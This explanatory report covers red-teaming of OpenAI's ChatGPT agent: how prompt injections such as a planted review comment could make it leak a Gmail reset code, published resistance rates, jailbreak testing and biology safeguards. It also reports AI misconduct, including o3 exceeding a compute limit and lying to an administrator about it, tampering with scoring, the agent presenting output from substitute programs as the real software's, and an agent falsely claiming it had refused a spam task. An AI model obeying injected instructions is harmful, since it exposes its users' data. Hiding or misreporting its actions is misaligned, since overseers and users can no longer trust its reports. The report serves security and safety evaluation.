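# Red-Teaming Findings for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent (July 2025)

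## What was ChatGPT agent, and what does it mean to red-team it?

ChatGPT agent was a mode of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in which an AI model carried out tasks on its own computer. It browsed websites, ran code, filled in forms, and read a user's email or calendar if the user had connected them. OpenAI released it on 17 July 2025 and withdrew it in the summer of 2026. Before the launch and for a time after it, people inside and outside the company tried to make the agent fail or cause harm. This practice is called red teaming, after military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy.

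Much of the public evidence about those tests comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a release, covering the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Because the developer decides what goes in, the card is worth checking against other accounts where they exist.

The model behind the agent belonged to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025 and trained to reason at length before answering. Two of the agent's main abilities came from older OpenAI products, Operator and deep research. Operator was an agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen, scrolling, clicking and typing. Deep research searched the web in many steps and wrote long reports on what it found. As OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explained, Operator could not analyse a subject in depth,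 while deep research could not work a website's controls or reach pages behind a login. Users were also sending Operator many requests that suited deep research better.

OpenAI therefore gave one model both sets of abilities and added two more. A terminal, a text window for typing commands, let the model write and run programs. Connectors let it read a user's data in other services, such as Gmail, GitHub or Google Drive. The browsers and the terminal ran on one virtual computer, a simulated machine separate from the user's device, so the model could download a file from a website, change it in the terminal and view the result in the browser.

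ChatGPT agent was capable for mid-2025, but uneven. It scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure information on the web, 17.4 percentage points above deep research. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing realistic spreadsheets, its best score was 45.5%, compared with 71.3% for people.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user wants to take five friends to dinner next week. The user selects agent mode in ChatGPT and asks it to find a free evening, choose a restaurant that costs less than $50 per person, and book a table.

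The agent first uses the connectors to read the user's calendar and find a free evening, then searches recent emails to see who is coming and what they cannot eat. At launch the connectors were read-only, so the user had to log in through the browser before the agent could change anything in those services.

The agent then looks for restaurants, probably using the text-based one of its two browsers, which is suited to reading a lot of text quickly. It goes through menus, reviews and price lists. Once it has a dozen candidates, it uses the terminal to write a short program that adds tax and tip, divides by six and sorts the results. It could also save the comparison as a spreadsheet for the user to edit.

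Booking the table is harder because a reservation page has buttons and a pop-up calendar designed for human eyes, so the agent uses its visual browser. The software takes a screenshot of the page, the model works out from the picture where to click or type, and a new screenshot shows the result. This repeats until the form is complete.

If the restaurant's site asks for a login, the agent pauses and invites the user to take control of the browser and type the password. The software captures no screenshots in this takeover mode, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, so the model does not see what the user enters. This protects little beyond the password, because the agent is logged in to the account once the user hands back control. Cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, also remain after the task ends unless the user clears them or they expire.

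OpenAI trained the agent to ask the user for confirmation before any action with consequences outside the chat, such as making a purchase or sending an email. A task usually took 5 to 30 minutes. The user could follow a running commentary on the screen and interrupt at any point, or leave and wait for a phone notification. Many people would surely leave, since the appeal was handing over the work. For sensitive sites such as email and banking, OpenAI added watch mode, which paused the agent when the user stopped paying attention.

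### Release and withdrawal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, begins testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI launches the agent for Pro, Plus and Team subscribers and publishes the system card |
| 8 August 2025 | Enterprise and Edu customers gain access |
| 12 September 2025 | The findings of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK institute's American counterpart, become public |
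| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, the agent's successor |
| About 14 August 2026 | OpenAI's help page states that the agent is no longer available |

At launch, only paying customers could use the agent. Pro subscribers had 400 messages a month and other paying users had 40. People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait for access. The release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) list an August date for the Enterprise and Edu plans, which are for large organisations and education.

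The Information reported that ChatGPT agent peaked at four million weekly paying users around launch and fell below one million within months. These figures are cited secondhand from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, which put the peak at roughly 11% of the 35 million people then paying for ChatGPT. Some ChatGPT users did not understand what the agent was for, and others did not know it existed. Slowness, unreliability and cybersecurity problems also contributed to the decline, but the article does not separate the effect of security from the other causes. About six months after launch, OpenAI was already turning to narrower agents, such as one for product research.

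The exact day of the withdrawal is unclear. In early June 2026 the help page still described agent mode as available on the paid plans. By about 14 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page said the agent was "no longer available" and directed readers to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have no entry for the agent's removal between 25 June and 30 October, although they cover changes as small as a new sticker pack and include the 9 July announcement that OpenAI was retiring Atlas, its separate web browser. The release notes for Enterprise and Edu customers have no entry for the removal either, from early June to early September.

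ChatGPT agent may not have disappeared on a single day. A Plus subscriber posting as Bradleycooper on OpenAI's user forum reported, in *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, that the option had vanished from the menu without notice. A support representative replied that the company was investigating and suggested typing "@agent" instead. Some users regained access that way or by narrowing the browser window, but another wrote that "@agent" had worked one day and failed the next.

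OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work without mentioning the older agent. In later posts to the *Agent mode menu disappeared* thread, subscribers concluded that Work had replaced the agent and complained that it did less. One found that Work could open LinkedIn but had to stop at the login page. On 25 August, OpenAI gave Work the ability to use signed-in websites for Plus and Pro subscribers. Because the agent has been withdrawn, outside researchers can no longer repeat the 2025 tests on the product itself.

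### Two kinds of attacker

In the dinner example, suppose the agent is reading restaurant reviews and comes to a comment planted by an attacker. The comment contains instructions to look in the user's Gmail for a password reset code and send it to a certain website. OpenAI's help page describes nearly the same case. This attack is a prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an AI reads to make the AI act against its user's wishes. The attacker can put the instructions in plain view or hide them in parts of a web page that no human visitor would see.

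Such attacks are possible because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's comment in the same stream of text and has to determine which instructions to follow. A model that has learned to follow instructions may follow the ones in the comment, even though a person reading the reviews would find them absurd.

If the agent sends the code, that is data exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it. An injection can also lead the agent to take an action the user never wanted or to give a wrong answer. The more an agent can access and do, the more damage an injection can cause. A chatbot without tools can only write something false, whereas the agent in the dinner example can read private emails and strangers' writing and send information out, all within one task. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that the new tools and wider audience made the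 agent's "overall risk profile" higher than that of its predecessors.

The other main danger is a user who wants to do harm and asks the agent for help, whereas in a prompt injection the user is innocent and usually the victim. OpenAI's rules required the agent to refuse requests such as digging up personal data that people expect to stay private, gambling, or transferring money between bank accounts. The most serious requests concerned biological and chemical weapons. A user who is refused may try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker who finds one does not need a new one for each request.

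Jailbreaks and prompt injections both use words chosen to mislead a model, and writers often confuse them. OpenAI itself calls one of its tests "prompt injection hijacking", but in that test the user tries to make the model say "access granted" against the developer's instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak.

Prompt injection and malicious users call for different defences. Asking for confirmation is a sensible protection against prompt injection, since an honest user who sees that the agent is about to email a reset code to a stranger will stop it. It doesn't help when the user wants the harmful result and will click "yes". OpenAI's list of safeguards partly reflects this, since it includes user confirmations among the measures against injections but not among those against harmful requests. However, it lists watch mode under both, and it is hard to see how much watch mode could achieve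 against a malicious user, since it relies on the user's supervision. Against such a user, the developer has to rely on the model's refusals, monitoring, and account closures.

OpenAI also considered the risk that the agent might make a mistake without any attacker involved, such as buying the wrong product or typing the user's personal details into a form that did not need them. The company tested for such errors, but it directed its human red teaming at prompt injection and biological risk.

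### How red teaming differs from other tests

Much of the system card reports evaluations, which are fixed sets of test cases with scores. One of them, StrongReject, takes requests for forbidden content and inserts a known jailbreak into each. The agent avoided unsafe answers in 98.7% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the category, about the same as o3. This is reassuring, but only about tricks that somebody has already written down. Real attackers look at what failed and try something else, and red teamers do the same. Their finding is often a working attack, and a single success can matter more than many failures because other people may be able to copy it.

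Safety testers also need to know what a model could do if its refusals failed. The ordinary version is a poor guide because it may refuse to explain a laboratory procedure even if it is able to. OpenAI therefore trained and tested a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse requests. The company noted that even these results are a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might draw out more.

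Measurements like these feed into the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm and deciding which safeguards they require. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI treated the agent as having reached that level as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could do this.

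Several cybersecurity organisations and OpenAI's own staff attacked the agent with prompt injections, focusing on techniques that could extract data. OpenAI used the findings to guide its evaluations and defences during development, but it left the specific attacks out of the system card "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers". That reason is fair, but the omission means outsiders can't judge from the card how inventive the attackers were or how long they had to work before an attack succeeded.

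## How did testing change when the tools were merged into one agent?

An attacker can steal a user's data through an AI agent only if the agent reads text the attacker wrote, accesses the user's private data, and sends it somewhere the attacker can see it. Operator and deep research, the two products OpenAI merged in July 2025, differed in how much of this they could do at launch.

| | Operator (January 2025) | Deep research (February 2025) | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) |
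|---|---|---|---|
| Read untrusted content | Yes, whatever appeared on its screen | Yes, many web pages per task | Yes, as screenshots or as text |
| Reach private data | Yes, in accounts the user had logged into | Only what the user typed or uploaded | Yes, in logged-in accounts and through connectors |
| Send data out or act | Yes, by clicking and typing on websites | Hardly: no web addresses of its own making, no internet for its code | Yes, by clicking and typing, plus limited downloads from the terminal |

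Deep research was the safer of the two older products. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI did not let the model construct arbitrary web addresses, because an address can carry data. If a model requests a page whose address ends in "?key=1234", whoever runs that site receives the key. Because the model had few ways to leak data, most of the published injection tests measured whether attacks could cause false answers. An attack succeeded if, for example, the model ended its report with the word "hacked" or recommended the attacker's website. Deep research later gained connectors, and researchers used its Gmail connector to leak personal data, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability*.

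Operator already had all three abilities, so some of the danger existed before the merger. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) includes an example in which Operator opens a Gmail inbox and finds an email, addressed to it by name, with orders to complete a survey. But Operator did everything through screenshots, which limited what it could copy. In one test, it reached the right page of a genetic database in all ten attempts but never reported the first 60 letters of the sequence correctly. It had the same trouble with API keys, the long random strings that programs use as passwords. A model that receives a page or an email as text should copy such strings much more easily.

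In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a version of o3. OpenAI's *Addendum to OpenAI o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explained that this version still had no terminal or coding environment of its own. ChatGPT agent added a terminal, the deep research tool's fast reading, and direct access to users' inboxes.

### The reset code, step by step

In the dinner example, the attacker plants a comment instructing the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an outside website. Presumably the attacker has already clicked "forgot password" for one of the user's accounts, so that a fresh code is waiting in the inbox.

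The agent reaches the comment through the text browser. Operator could have read it too, but slowly, one screen at a time. An agent that reads dozens of pages of reviews has more chances to encounter an attack.

The agent gets the code through the Gmail connector. Read-only access doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only needs the code to be read. The user may have had a good reason to turn the connector on, since the agent needed it to plan the dinner. If the agent had opened Gmail in its visual browser instead, watch mode should have paused the task when the user stopped paying attention. OpenAI described watch mode only for the visual browser, so reading the inbox through the connector apparently would not have triggered it.

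The agent then uses the visual browser to open the attacker's site, type the code into a form and press a button. The terminal would have been poorly suited to this because, at launch, OpenAI limited its network requests to downloading images and certain datasets.

Deep research, as first released, would have read the comment but could not have completed the attack, because it had no access to the inbox. Operator could have completed it if the user had logged into Gmail, but it was supposed to pause there as soon as the user left the page. ChatGPT agent could continue while the user was away.

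### Why good chat scores say little about actions

OpenAI gave the agent the tests it had used on earlier chat models. On the standard test of requests for forbidden content, the agent scored 100% in six of eight categories and 98.8% in the worst. OpenAI acknowledged that this test had become too easy to be informative and added a harder one, based on longer conversations like those of real users. The agent did better than o3 in all eleven categories of the harder test, though its scores ranged from 80.3% for threatening harassment to 98.9% for extremism. The agent was roughly level with o3 against known jailbreaks and in tests where a user's message conflicts with the system message, the standing instructions that the company gives the model.

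In all of these tests, the user makes the bad request, openly or in disguise, and the harm is in the model's reply. In the reset code attack, the user is only trying to arrange dinner, and the harm comes from whose instruction the agent follows and where it sends the code. Agents routinely open emails, read numbers and fill in forms, so the transcript might contain no sentence that breaks a content policy. Even the tests with conflicting messages miss this, because the company and the user both have some right to instruct the model, while the author of a restaurant review has none.

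OpenAI therefore needed tests of what the agent did. It checked whether the agent ignored instructions on web pages, asked before buying something, and kept private data from going where the user had not intended. For accidental leaks, staff ran eight risky tasks by hand, and the agent passed them all, though eight is a small sample for a product with millions of users. In another test, the agent correctly refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, down from 98% for the o3 version of Operator. However, it had a perfect score for both kinds of illicit request in the standard chat test.

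Operator's results show the same gap. It gave no unsafe answers in the standard chat test, but that score did not reveal its weakness to prompt injection. It was susceptible to 23% of the 31 prompt injections that OpenAI tried on the finished model. OpenAI had chosen scenarios that had worked against older versions, so 23% is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed on the open web.

The gap also appears when the user is the attacker. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarises experiments in which Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o as a chatbot with GPT-4o in control of a browser. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time in chat. The browser agent did the harmful task 74% of the time when the researchers directly asked it to, and 100% of the time when they combined attacks. Chiang and colleagues found that a web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the underlying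 model refused on its own. They traced part of the weakness to how agents work, including the way they generate one action after another. One plausible explanation is that the harmful purpose of a task may influence a model less when it is deciding where to click next than when it is answering a single question.

Training can narrow this gap. Operator was also built on GPT-4o, and after OpenAI trained it on harmful agent tasks, it refused 97% of such tasks in the company's own test. A chat score doesn't show whether the developer has done this training.

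Grading an agent is harder, too. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a study of methods for attacking agents, describes an agent that submitted spam as asked and then wrote that it could not do so. A grader who read only the final answer would have counted this as a refusal. To catch such cases, testers have to check what happened on the website.

### When the agent can look up the answers

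Live browsing also made it harder to measure the agent's capabilities. A capability test should show whether a model can work something out, but a model with a browser may find a solution posted online and score well without having the skill. OpenAI calls this contamination. Keeping test questions out of a model's training data does not help if the model can search the web during the test.

Browsing raised o3's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, from 49% to 95.4%. Looking up the answers is legitimate here, since people who ask ChatGPT a factual question want it to do that. ChatGPT agent scored slightly lower than o3 with browsing, at 91.4%. When OpenAI investigated, it found cases where the agent's more thorough research had turned up possible flaws in the official answers.

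In a capture-the-flag hacking challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string, the "flag". A model that finds the flag in a published solution has shown only that it can search. Many cases are less clear. When OpenAI tested deep research, it noted that a model may come across part of a solution without looking for it, or may search for a solution and find only one for a different challenge. OpenAI did not think the second case should count as contamination.

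For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI therefore concentrated on results without browsing in its capture-the-flag tests and its simulated attacks on small computer networks. It also replaced many of the old challenges with harder ones, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower, and retested o3 and o4-mini to keep the comparison fair. The agent was about as good at hacking as those two models.

In other tests, OpenAI left the browser on and tried to catch cheating. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it blocked websites where it had seen the model find answers. A second model examined everything the agent's tools returned. An attempt counted as wrong if the agent had opened a page whose main purpose was to give the exact answer, according to a footnote in the launch announcement. For biology, OpenAI used some unpublished questions. For a public test about faulty laboratory procedures,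 it removed more contamination and found that o3's score fell below the 43% it had reported a few months earlier.

Switching the browser off makes a score easier to interpret, but customers received an agent with a browser. Someone who wanted to misuse it could use an answer whether the model worked it out or found it online. The tests without browsing are therefore good evidence about the model's own hacking skill, but weaker evidence about what someone could do with the complete agent.

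### Testing the model and testing the product

Removing the browser is one example of a wider choice testers face about what to test. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, distinguish the model, which is the trained neural network, from the product, which is the application people use, and the system, which is the product together with its monitoring, staff, users and surroundings. They argue that red teamers should concentrate on the product and the system, because a safe model can become dangerous once it has tools. For example, creating and saving a sensitive image may be harmless, and an email tool has many innocent uses, but an agent that emails the image to the wrong person does harm.

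OpenAI's published prompt-injection scores for ChatGPT agent measure the model alone. The company said the tests did not cover its "full end-to-end stack" of defences. An attack that worked on the model might still have failed against a customer because a monitor detected it or the user refused to confirm the action.

It is unknown how often that would have happened. OpenAI had tested Operator's injection monitor separately, and it caught 99% of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. The company wrote that ChatGPT agent had several monitors and filters against injections, but gave no detection rates for them. Even with those rates, multiplying the model's failure rate by the monitors' miss rate could give the wrong answer, because the attacks that get past a model may also get past its monitor. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards both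 separately and in realistic conditions.

One drawback of testing a product is that the developer can change it at any time. The agent's behaviour appeared to change while SecureBio, an outside group, was still testing it.

### Who tested what

OpenAI had red-teamed the two older products, Operator and deep research, broadly. For Operator, it recruited people in twenty countries who together spoke two dozen languages. Its own staff first attacked a version without safeguards, with instructions to step in before the model did real harm. The outside testers then attacked a version with safeguards, sometimes using mock websites and emails. OpenAI acknowledged that these precautions may have kept them from finding the worst cases. For deep research, outside testers examined privacy, forbidden content, several kinds of dangerous advice, jailbreaks and prompt injections.

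For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI narrowed human red teaming to prompt injection and biology, and it published far more about the biology testing. For most of the biology testers, it reported how many there were or what qualifications they had, and often how many hours they spent. It did not name the cybersecurity organisations that tested prompt injection or say how many of their attacks worked.

| Testers | What they tested before launch | Access and time |
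|---|---|---|
| Several cybersecurity organisations | Prompt injection | Not published |
| OpenAI staff | Prompt injections that could extract data | Not published |
| Experts from Signature Science, a national security contractor | Whether the model could help design new biological threats | A version without safeguards |
| Eight members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | Difficult biology questions, tasks for agents, and willingness to help with dangerous work | Helpful-only version through ChatGPT; two virologists spent about 10 hours on manual red teaming |
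| Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts | How well the agent did dangerous biological tasks, and whom it could help | Helpful-only version, 3–5 hours |
| 16 red teamers with relevant PhDs | Jailbreaks of the biological safeguards | Pre-release product with early safeguards |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | Jailbreaks of the biological safeguards | 40 hours over two weeks |
| Experienced red teamers without a biology background, then contractors trained in other sciences | Whether the agent helped them answer questions about making biological weapons | Pre-release product; at least a day of practice, then two 60-minute quizzes, one of them without the agent |
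| CAISI | Biological safeguards | Prototypes, with queries supplied by OpenAI |
| UK AISI | Biological safeguards | As for CAISI, plus internal policy text and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors |

Testers' access limited what they could conclude. Tests of the helpful-only version could not show whether the released agent would have refused. The 16 red teamers with PhDs had to get past the safeguards, so if they failed to obtain an answer, the model might still have known it.

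UK AISI had more information than an ordinary attacker would, which made weaknesses easier to find. Its successes therefore don't show how quickly an outsider would have found them. Its early rounds also used o3 and older safeguards, and testers later reproduced the successful attacks in early versions of the agent. Before launch, UK AISI and CAISI both worked from biological queries that OpenAI had chosen, so they were not searching freely for any possible failure. CAISI later examined the released agent. OpenAI also opened a bug bounty for selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks of the biological safeguards after launch.

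### The missing misalignment tests

None of these testers was assigned to check whether the agent might deceive or work against its own user without an attacker involved. Researchers call such behaviour misalignment, and often call it scheming when the model hides what it is doing in order to reach a goal. About a week after launch, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, wrote in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* that OpenAI had tested earlier models for scheming and misalignment but "apparently didn't for ChatGPT Agent". Stein-Perlman still rated OpenAI's safety work on the release as similar in quality to that of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and better than that of every other AI company.

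MIT's AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents and their documentation, supports the criticism. Its list of the risks OpenAI evaluated contains no test of misalignment. The list includes "autonomy", but those tests measured the agent's skill at writing software and repeating AI research.

The omission stands out because OpenAI had published such tests for o3, a model of the same family, three months earlier. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes one in which the evaluation group Apollo Research gave a model 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator asked about this, it claimed to have stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation for its success. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. In one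 exercise to speed up a program, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments.

These results are a reason to test the agent, but they can't replace testing it. OpenAI had trained it further and given it the means to act in people's email and bank accounts, where a false report about what it had done could matter more than in a laboratory exercise. One sign of trouble appeared in the biology tests, where the agent could not run some protein design software, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real software's results. OpenAI disclosed this and noted that o3 had done something similar.

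OpenAI had used "misaligned" more loosely for Operator, to cover a model that makes a harmful mistake. It did test ChatGPT agent for mistakes, as with the eight tasks on leaking data. But those tests provide little evidence about whether an agent would knowingly hide a mistake, for example by hiding the receipt after realizing it had bought the wrong shoes.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Stein-Perlman. In September 2025 it published *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, based on research with Apollo. The research reported that o3, o4-mini and models from other companies sometimes withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. OpenAI referred readers to GPT-5, its next major model, for newer results.

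## How often did the agent obey instructions hidden in web pages?

In OpenAI's tests before the launch, ChatGPT agent obeyed hidden instructions in 0.5% to 33% of cases, depending on the browser it used, where the attacks came from and what the attacker wanted. It did worst against attacks like the theft of the reset code in the dinner example. It also did worse than the latest version of Operator on those attacks.

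OpenAI published four results. Each is the percentage of attacks that the model resisted, so a higher number is better.

| Test | Browser | ChatGPT agent | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks of mixed kinds | Text | 99.5% | No score | No score |
| Irrelevant instructions | Visual | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | Visual | 78% | 75% | 80% |
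| Stealing data the agent would have to fetch | Visual | 67% | 58% | 75% |

### What each test measured

OpenAI tested the text browser with synthetic examples, which normally means software wrote them. Some contained instructions unrelated to the user's task, and others were attempts to extract data. Operator has no score on this test because it worked only through screenshots.

Despite its 99.5% score, the text browser was not necessarily much safer than the visual one, because the two were tested against different attacks. OpenAI based the visual tests on scenarios from red teaming, and people trying to break a product usually write better attacks than a program generating examples in bulk. OpenAI published no score for the red teamers' attacks in the text browser, where the agent would probably read the restaurant reviews.

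In the dinner example, an irrelevant instruction might be a comment telling the agent to fill in a survey or recommend a particular restaurant. The agent ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions when it used the visual browser.

The test on data already in the conversation covers a more harmful request, which is to send an attacker information the agent has already read. By the time the agent looks at restaurants, for example, it has read the user's calendar and knows who is coming and what they cannot eat. An attacker's page might contain an instruction to type these details into a "reservation form". The agent resisted 78% of such attacks.

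In the last test, the agent had to fetch the data first, as with the reset code. It resisted only 67% of these attacks. The agent and both versions of Operator all did worse here than on data already in the conversation, even though these attacks required several steps that the user never asked for, and the model could have noticed the problem at any of them. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but the two sets may have contained attacks of different strength.

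None of the four results is for an attack that crosses between tools, as the theft of the reset code does.

### Better than one Operator, worse than the other

ChatGPT agent did better than the original GPT-4o version of Operator on all three visual tests. Some press coverage reported only that comparison. The day after the launch, VentureBeat listed the improvements over the GPT-4o version, including a gain of nine percentage points on data the agent would have to fetch, but didn't mention the o3 version.

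But OpenAI had been running the o3 version in Operator since May 2025. The new agent followed 5% of irrelevant instructions, compared with 11% for the o3 version. It was slightly worse at protecting data already in the conversation and clearly worse at refusing to fetch data, failing 33% of the time instead of 25%.

OpenAI gave no reason for the decline, so what follows is conjecture.

The attacks may have been better suited to ChatGPT agent than to o3 Operator. OpenAI's own red team concentrated on techniques for extracting data. If it developed them against early versions of ChatGPT agent, the attacks would be fitted to that model's weaknesses rather than o3 Operator's. This would also explain why ChatGPT agent did worse only on the data tests.

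The agent's training is another possible explanation. OpenAI had taught it to collect information in one place and use it in another, for tasks such as planning a dinner or filling in a spreadsheet. An injected instruction to fetch data and send it somewhere looks much like this ordinary work, which Operator had practiced less. OpenAI had also given o3 Operator extra safety training for computer use, and some of the effect may have been lost when the company trained a model for a wider range of tasks. The agent's lower refusal rate on high-stakes financial tasks fits this explanation, since those tasks involve no injection.

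Operator may sometimes have appeared to resist attacks only because it made mistakes. It often misread long strings of characters, so an attack that needed it to copy a key could fail even though it had obeyed. OpenAI did not describe how it scored the tests, so it is unclear whether such cases counted as resistance. Mistakes can't fully explain the results, however, because the o3 Operator was more capable than the GPT-4o one and resisted far more attacks. In a later competition involving 13 models, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models with higher scores on hard science questions tended to resist injection slightly better, but the result was not statistically significant.

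Finally, some of the decline may be chance. This depends on how many attacks were in each test, and OpenAI did not publish that.

### What the percentages leave out

If OpenAI had tried 100 attacks on each model, an eight-point gap like that between 75% and 67% could easily be due to chance. If the two sets of results were independent, that gap would need roughly 250 attacks per model to be statistically significant by the usual test, and the two-point gap on data already in the conversation would need over 3,000. Running the same attacks on both models could reduce these numbers. Without knowing the sample sizes, a reader can treat the larger decline as a warning sign but can conclude little from the smaller one.

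Results also depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose. OpenAI had already compared the two versions of Operator on an older set of 31 injection scenarios and reported that the move to o3 cut the failure rate from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario. On the July test of fetching data, the same two versions were 17 points apart.

The test is harder than everyday browsing because it was built from promising attacks that red teamers discovered. A score of 67% therefore doesn't mean that a third of the malicious pages on the web would have worked. However, OpenAI also used the red teamers' findings to improve the model during development, and it did not state whether it kept the test attacks out of the training data. If the model was trained on similar attacks, it may have scored higher than it would against new ones.

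The percentages do not distinguish trivial failures from disastrous ones. When OpenAI tested the original Operator, it checked by hand the scenarios that still worked and judged only one truly concerning. The product's injection monitor caught that one. OpenAI published no such review for ChatGPT agent, so it is unclear whether the 33% consists mostly of leaked passwords or of harmless test strings.

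The largest omission from the July scores is the monitors, filters and user confirmations that surrounded the model. In May 2025, OpenAI had called Operator's monitor "the primary layer of defense".

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against its Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment. Safeguards reduced this to 2.09%, a cut of about 70%. The reduction may not be the same for ChatGPT agent, which had different safeguards and did different work.

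### Three attempts at 67%

An attacker can plant more than one comment. Suppose three comments each have a 33% chance of making the agent fetch the reset code, independently of one another. The chance that the agent resists all three is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.30, so at least one succeeds about 70% of the time. With five comments, the figure rises to about 86%.

This calculation shows why a resistance rate that sounds good can still be poor protection. It does not estimate the danger to a real user, partly because repeated attacks are rarely independent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment on agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers chose five malicious tasks, including sending a two-factor login code to a stranger, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If each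 attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. But some attacks work nearly every time and others hardly ever, so repeating an attack that hardly ever works adds little.

Later tests show the same pattern. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against strong prompt injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

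The 33% figure also applies only when the agent encounters a strong attack. Most restaurant reviews contain no attack, and OpenAI's tests did not measure how often users' agents came across one. When an agent did, the attack still had to get past the monitors and the user.

Other considerations suggest that the scores could make the agent look safer than it is. A fixed test uses existing attacks, but a determined attacker can design new ones for the current model. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Their red teamers then wrote new attacks for that model and tried them on tasks they had not used during development. CAISI reported that the best new attack worked 81% of the time. An attacker also doesn't need to succeed against any particular person, because if thousands of agents read a planted comment,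 even a low success rate yields victims.

The real risk could therefore have been well below 33%, or above it against a skilled attacker who had found a way around the monitors, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

### The attacks OpenAI kept to itself

Cybersecurity organisations and OpenAI's own staff, working in parallel, carried out the red teaming behind the visual tests. OpenAI withheld the attacks so as not to help future attackers. It also did not publish how many people took part, how long they worked, how many attacks they tried or how many succeeded.

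Dziemian and colleagues found good evidence for that concern when, after their competition, they tested attacks that had worked on one model against others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. A published attack that works on a well-defended agent could therefore also work on many weaker products, whose developers have had no time to prepare.

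This justifies keeping the wording of attacks secret, especially in the week of a launch. It much less clearly justifies withholding the number of testers, hours and successful attacks, which would be of little use to a criminal. OpenAI had been more open about Operator six months earlier, when it thanked nearly fifty red teamers by name, along with two organisations, Scale AI and Lysios. It also gave the size of its test sets and showed a screenshot of one attack, the email about a survey.

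As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues released their testing environment to everyone but published only 95 attacks. All 95 had worked on an openly available model, and none had worked on the closed commercial ones. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, and the US and UK government institutes received the complete data. OpenAI could have let outsiders check its work in a similar way without publishing instructions that attackers could use.

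OpenAI did later disclose an individual attack, after training against that type of attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an automated attacker to test the agent in the company's Atlas browser. In one case, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user wanted an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the chief executive instead. This suggests that a developer has less reason to keep an attack secret once it has a fix.

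The campaign had not found every vulnerability, since OpenAI acknowledged that CAISI later discovered two new ones in the released agent. The lack of published figures for the injection campaign also left room for confusion. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had given "16 PhD security researchers" 40 hours to test the product, but the 16 were biology red teamers, and the 40 hours were the time FAR.AI spent testing.

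By 2026 some developers were publishing more data on prompt injection. According to a VentureBeat comparison, Anthropic had published injection success rates for different uses of Claude Opus 4.6, for 1 to 200 attempts, and with safeguards on and off. OpenAI had published only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2.

### Measurement in late 2026

OpenAI did not continue the four tests. Three weeks after the agent's launch, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced three different ones, covering web research, the output of tools such as connectors, and coding, so no published series of scores covers both ChatGPT agent and the models of 2026.

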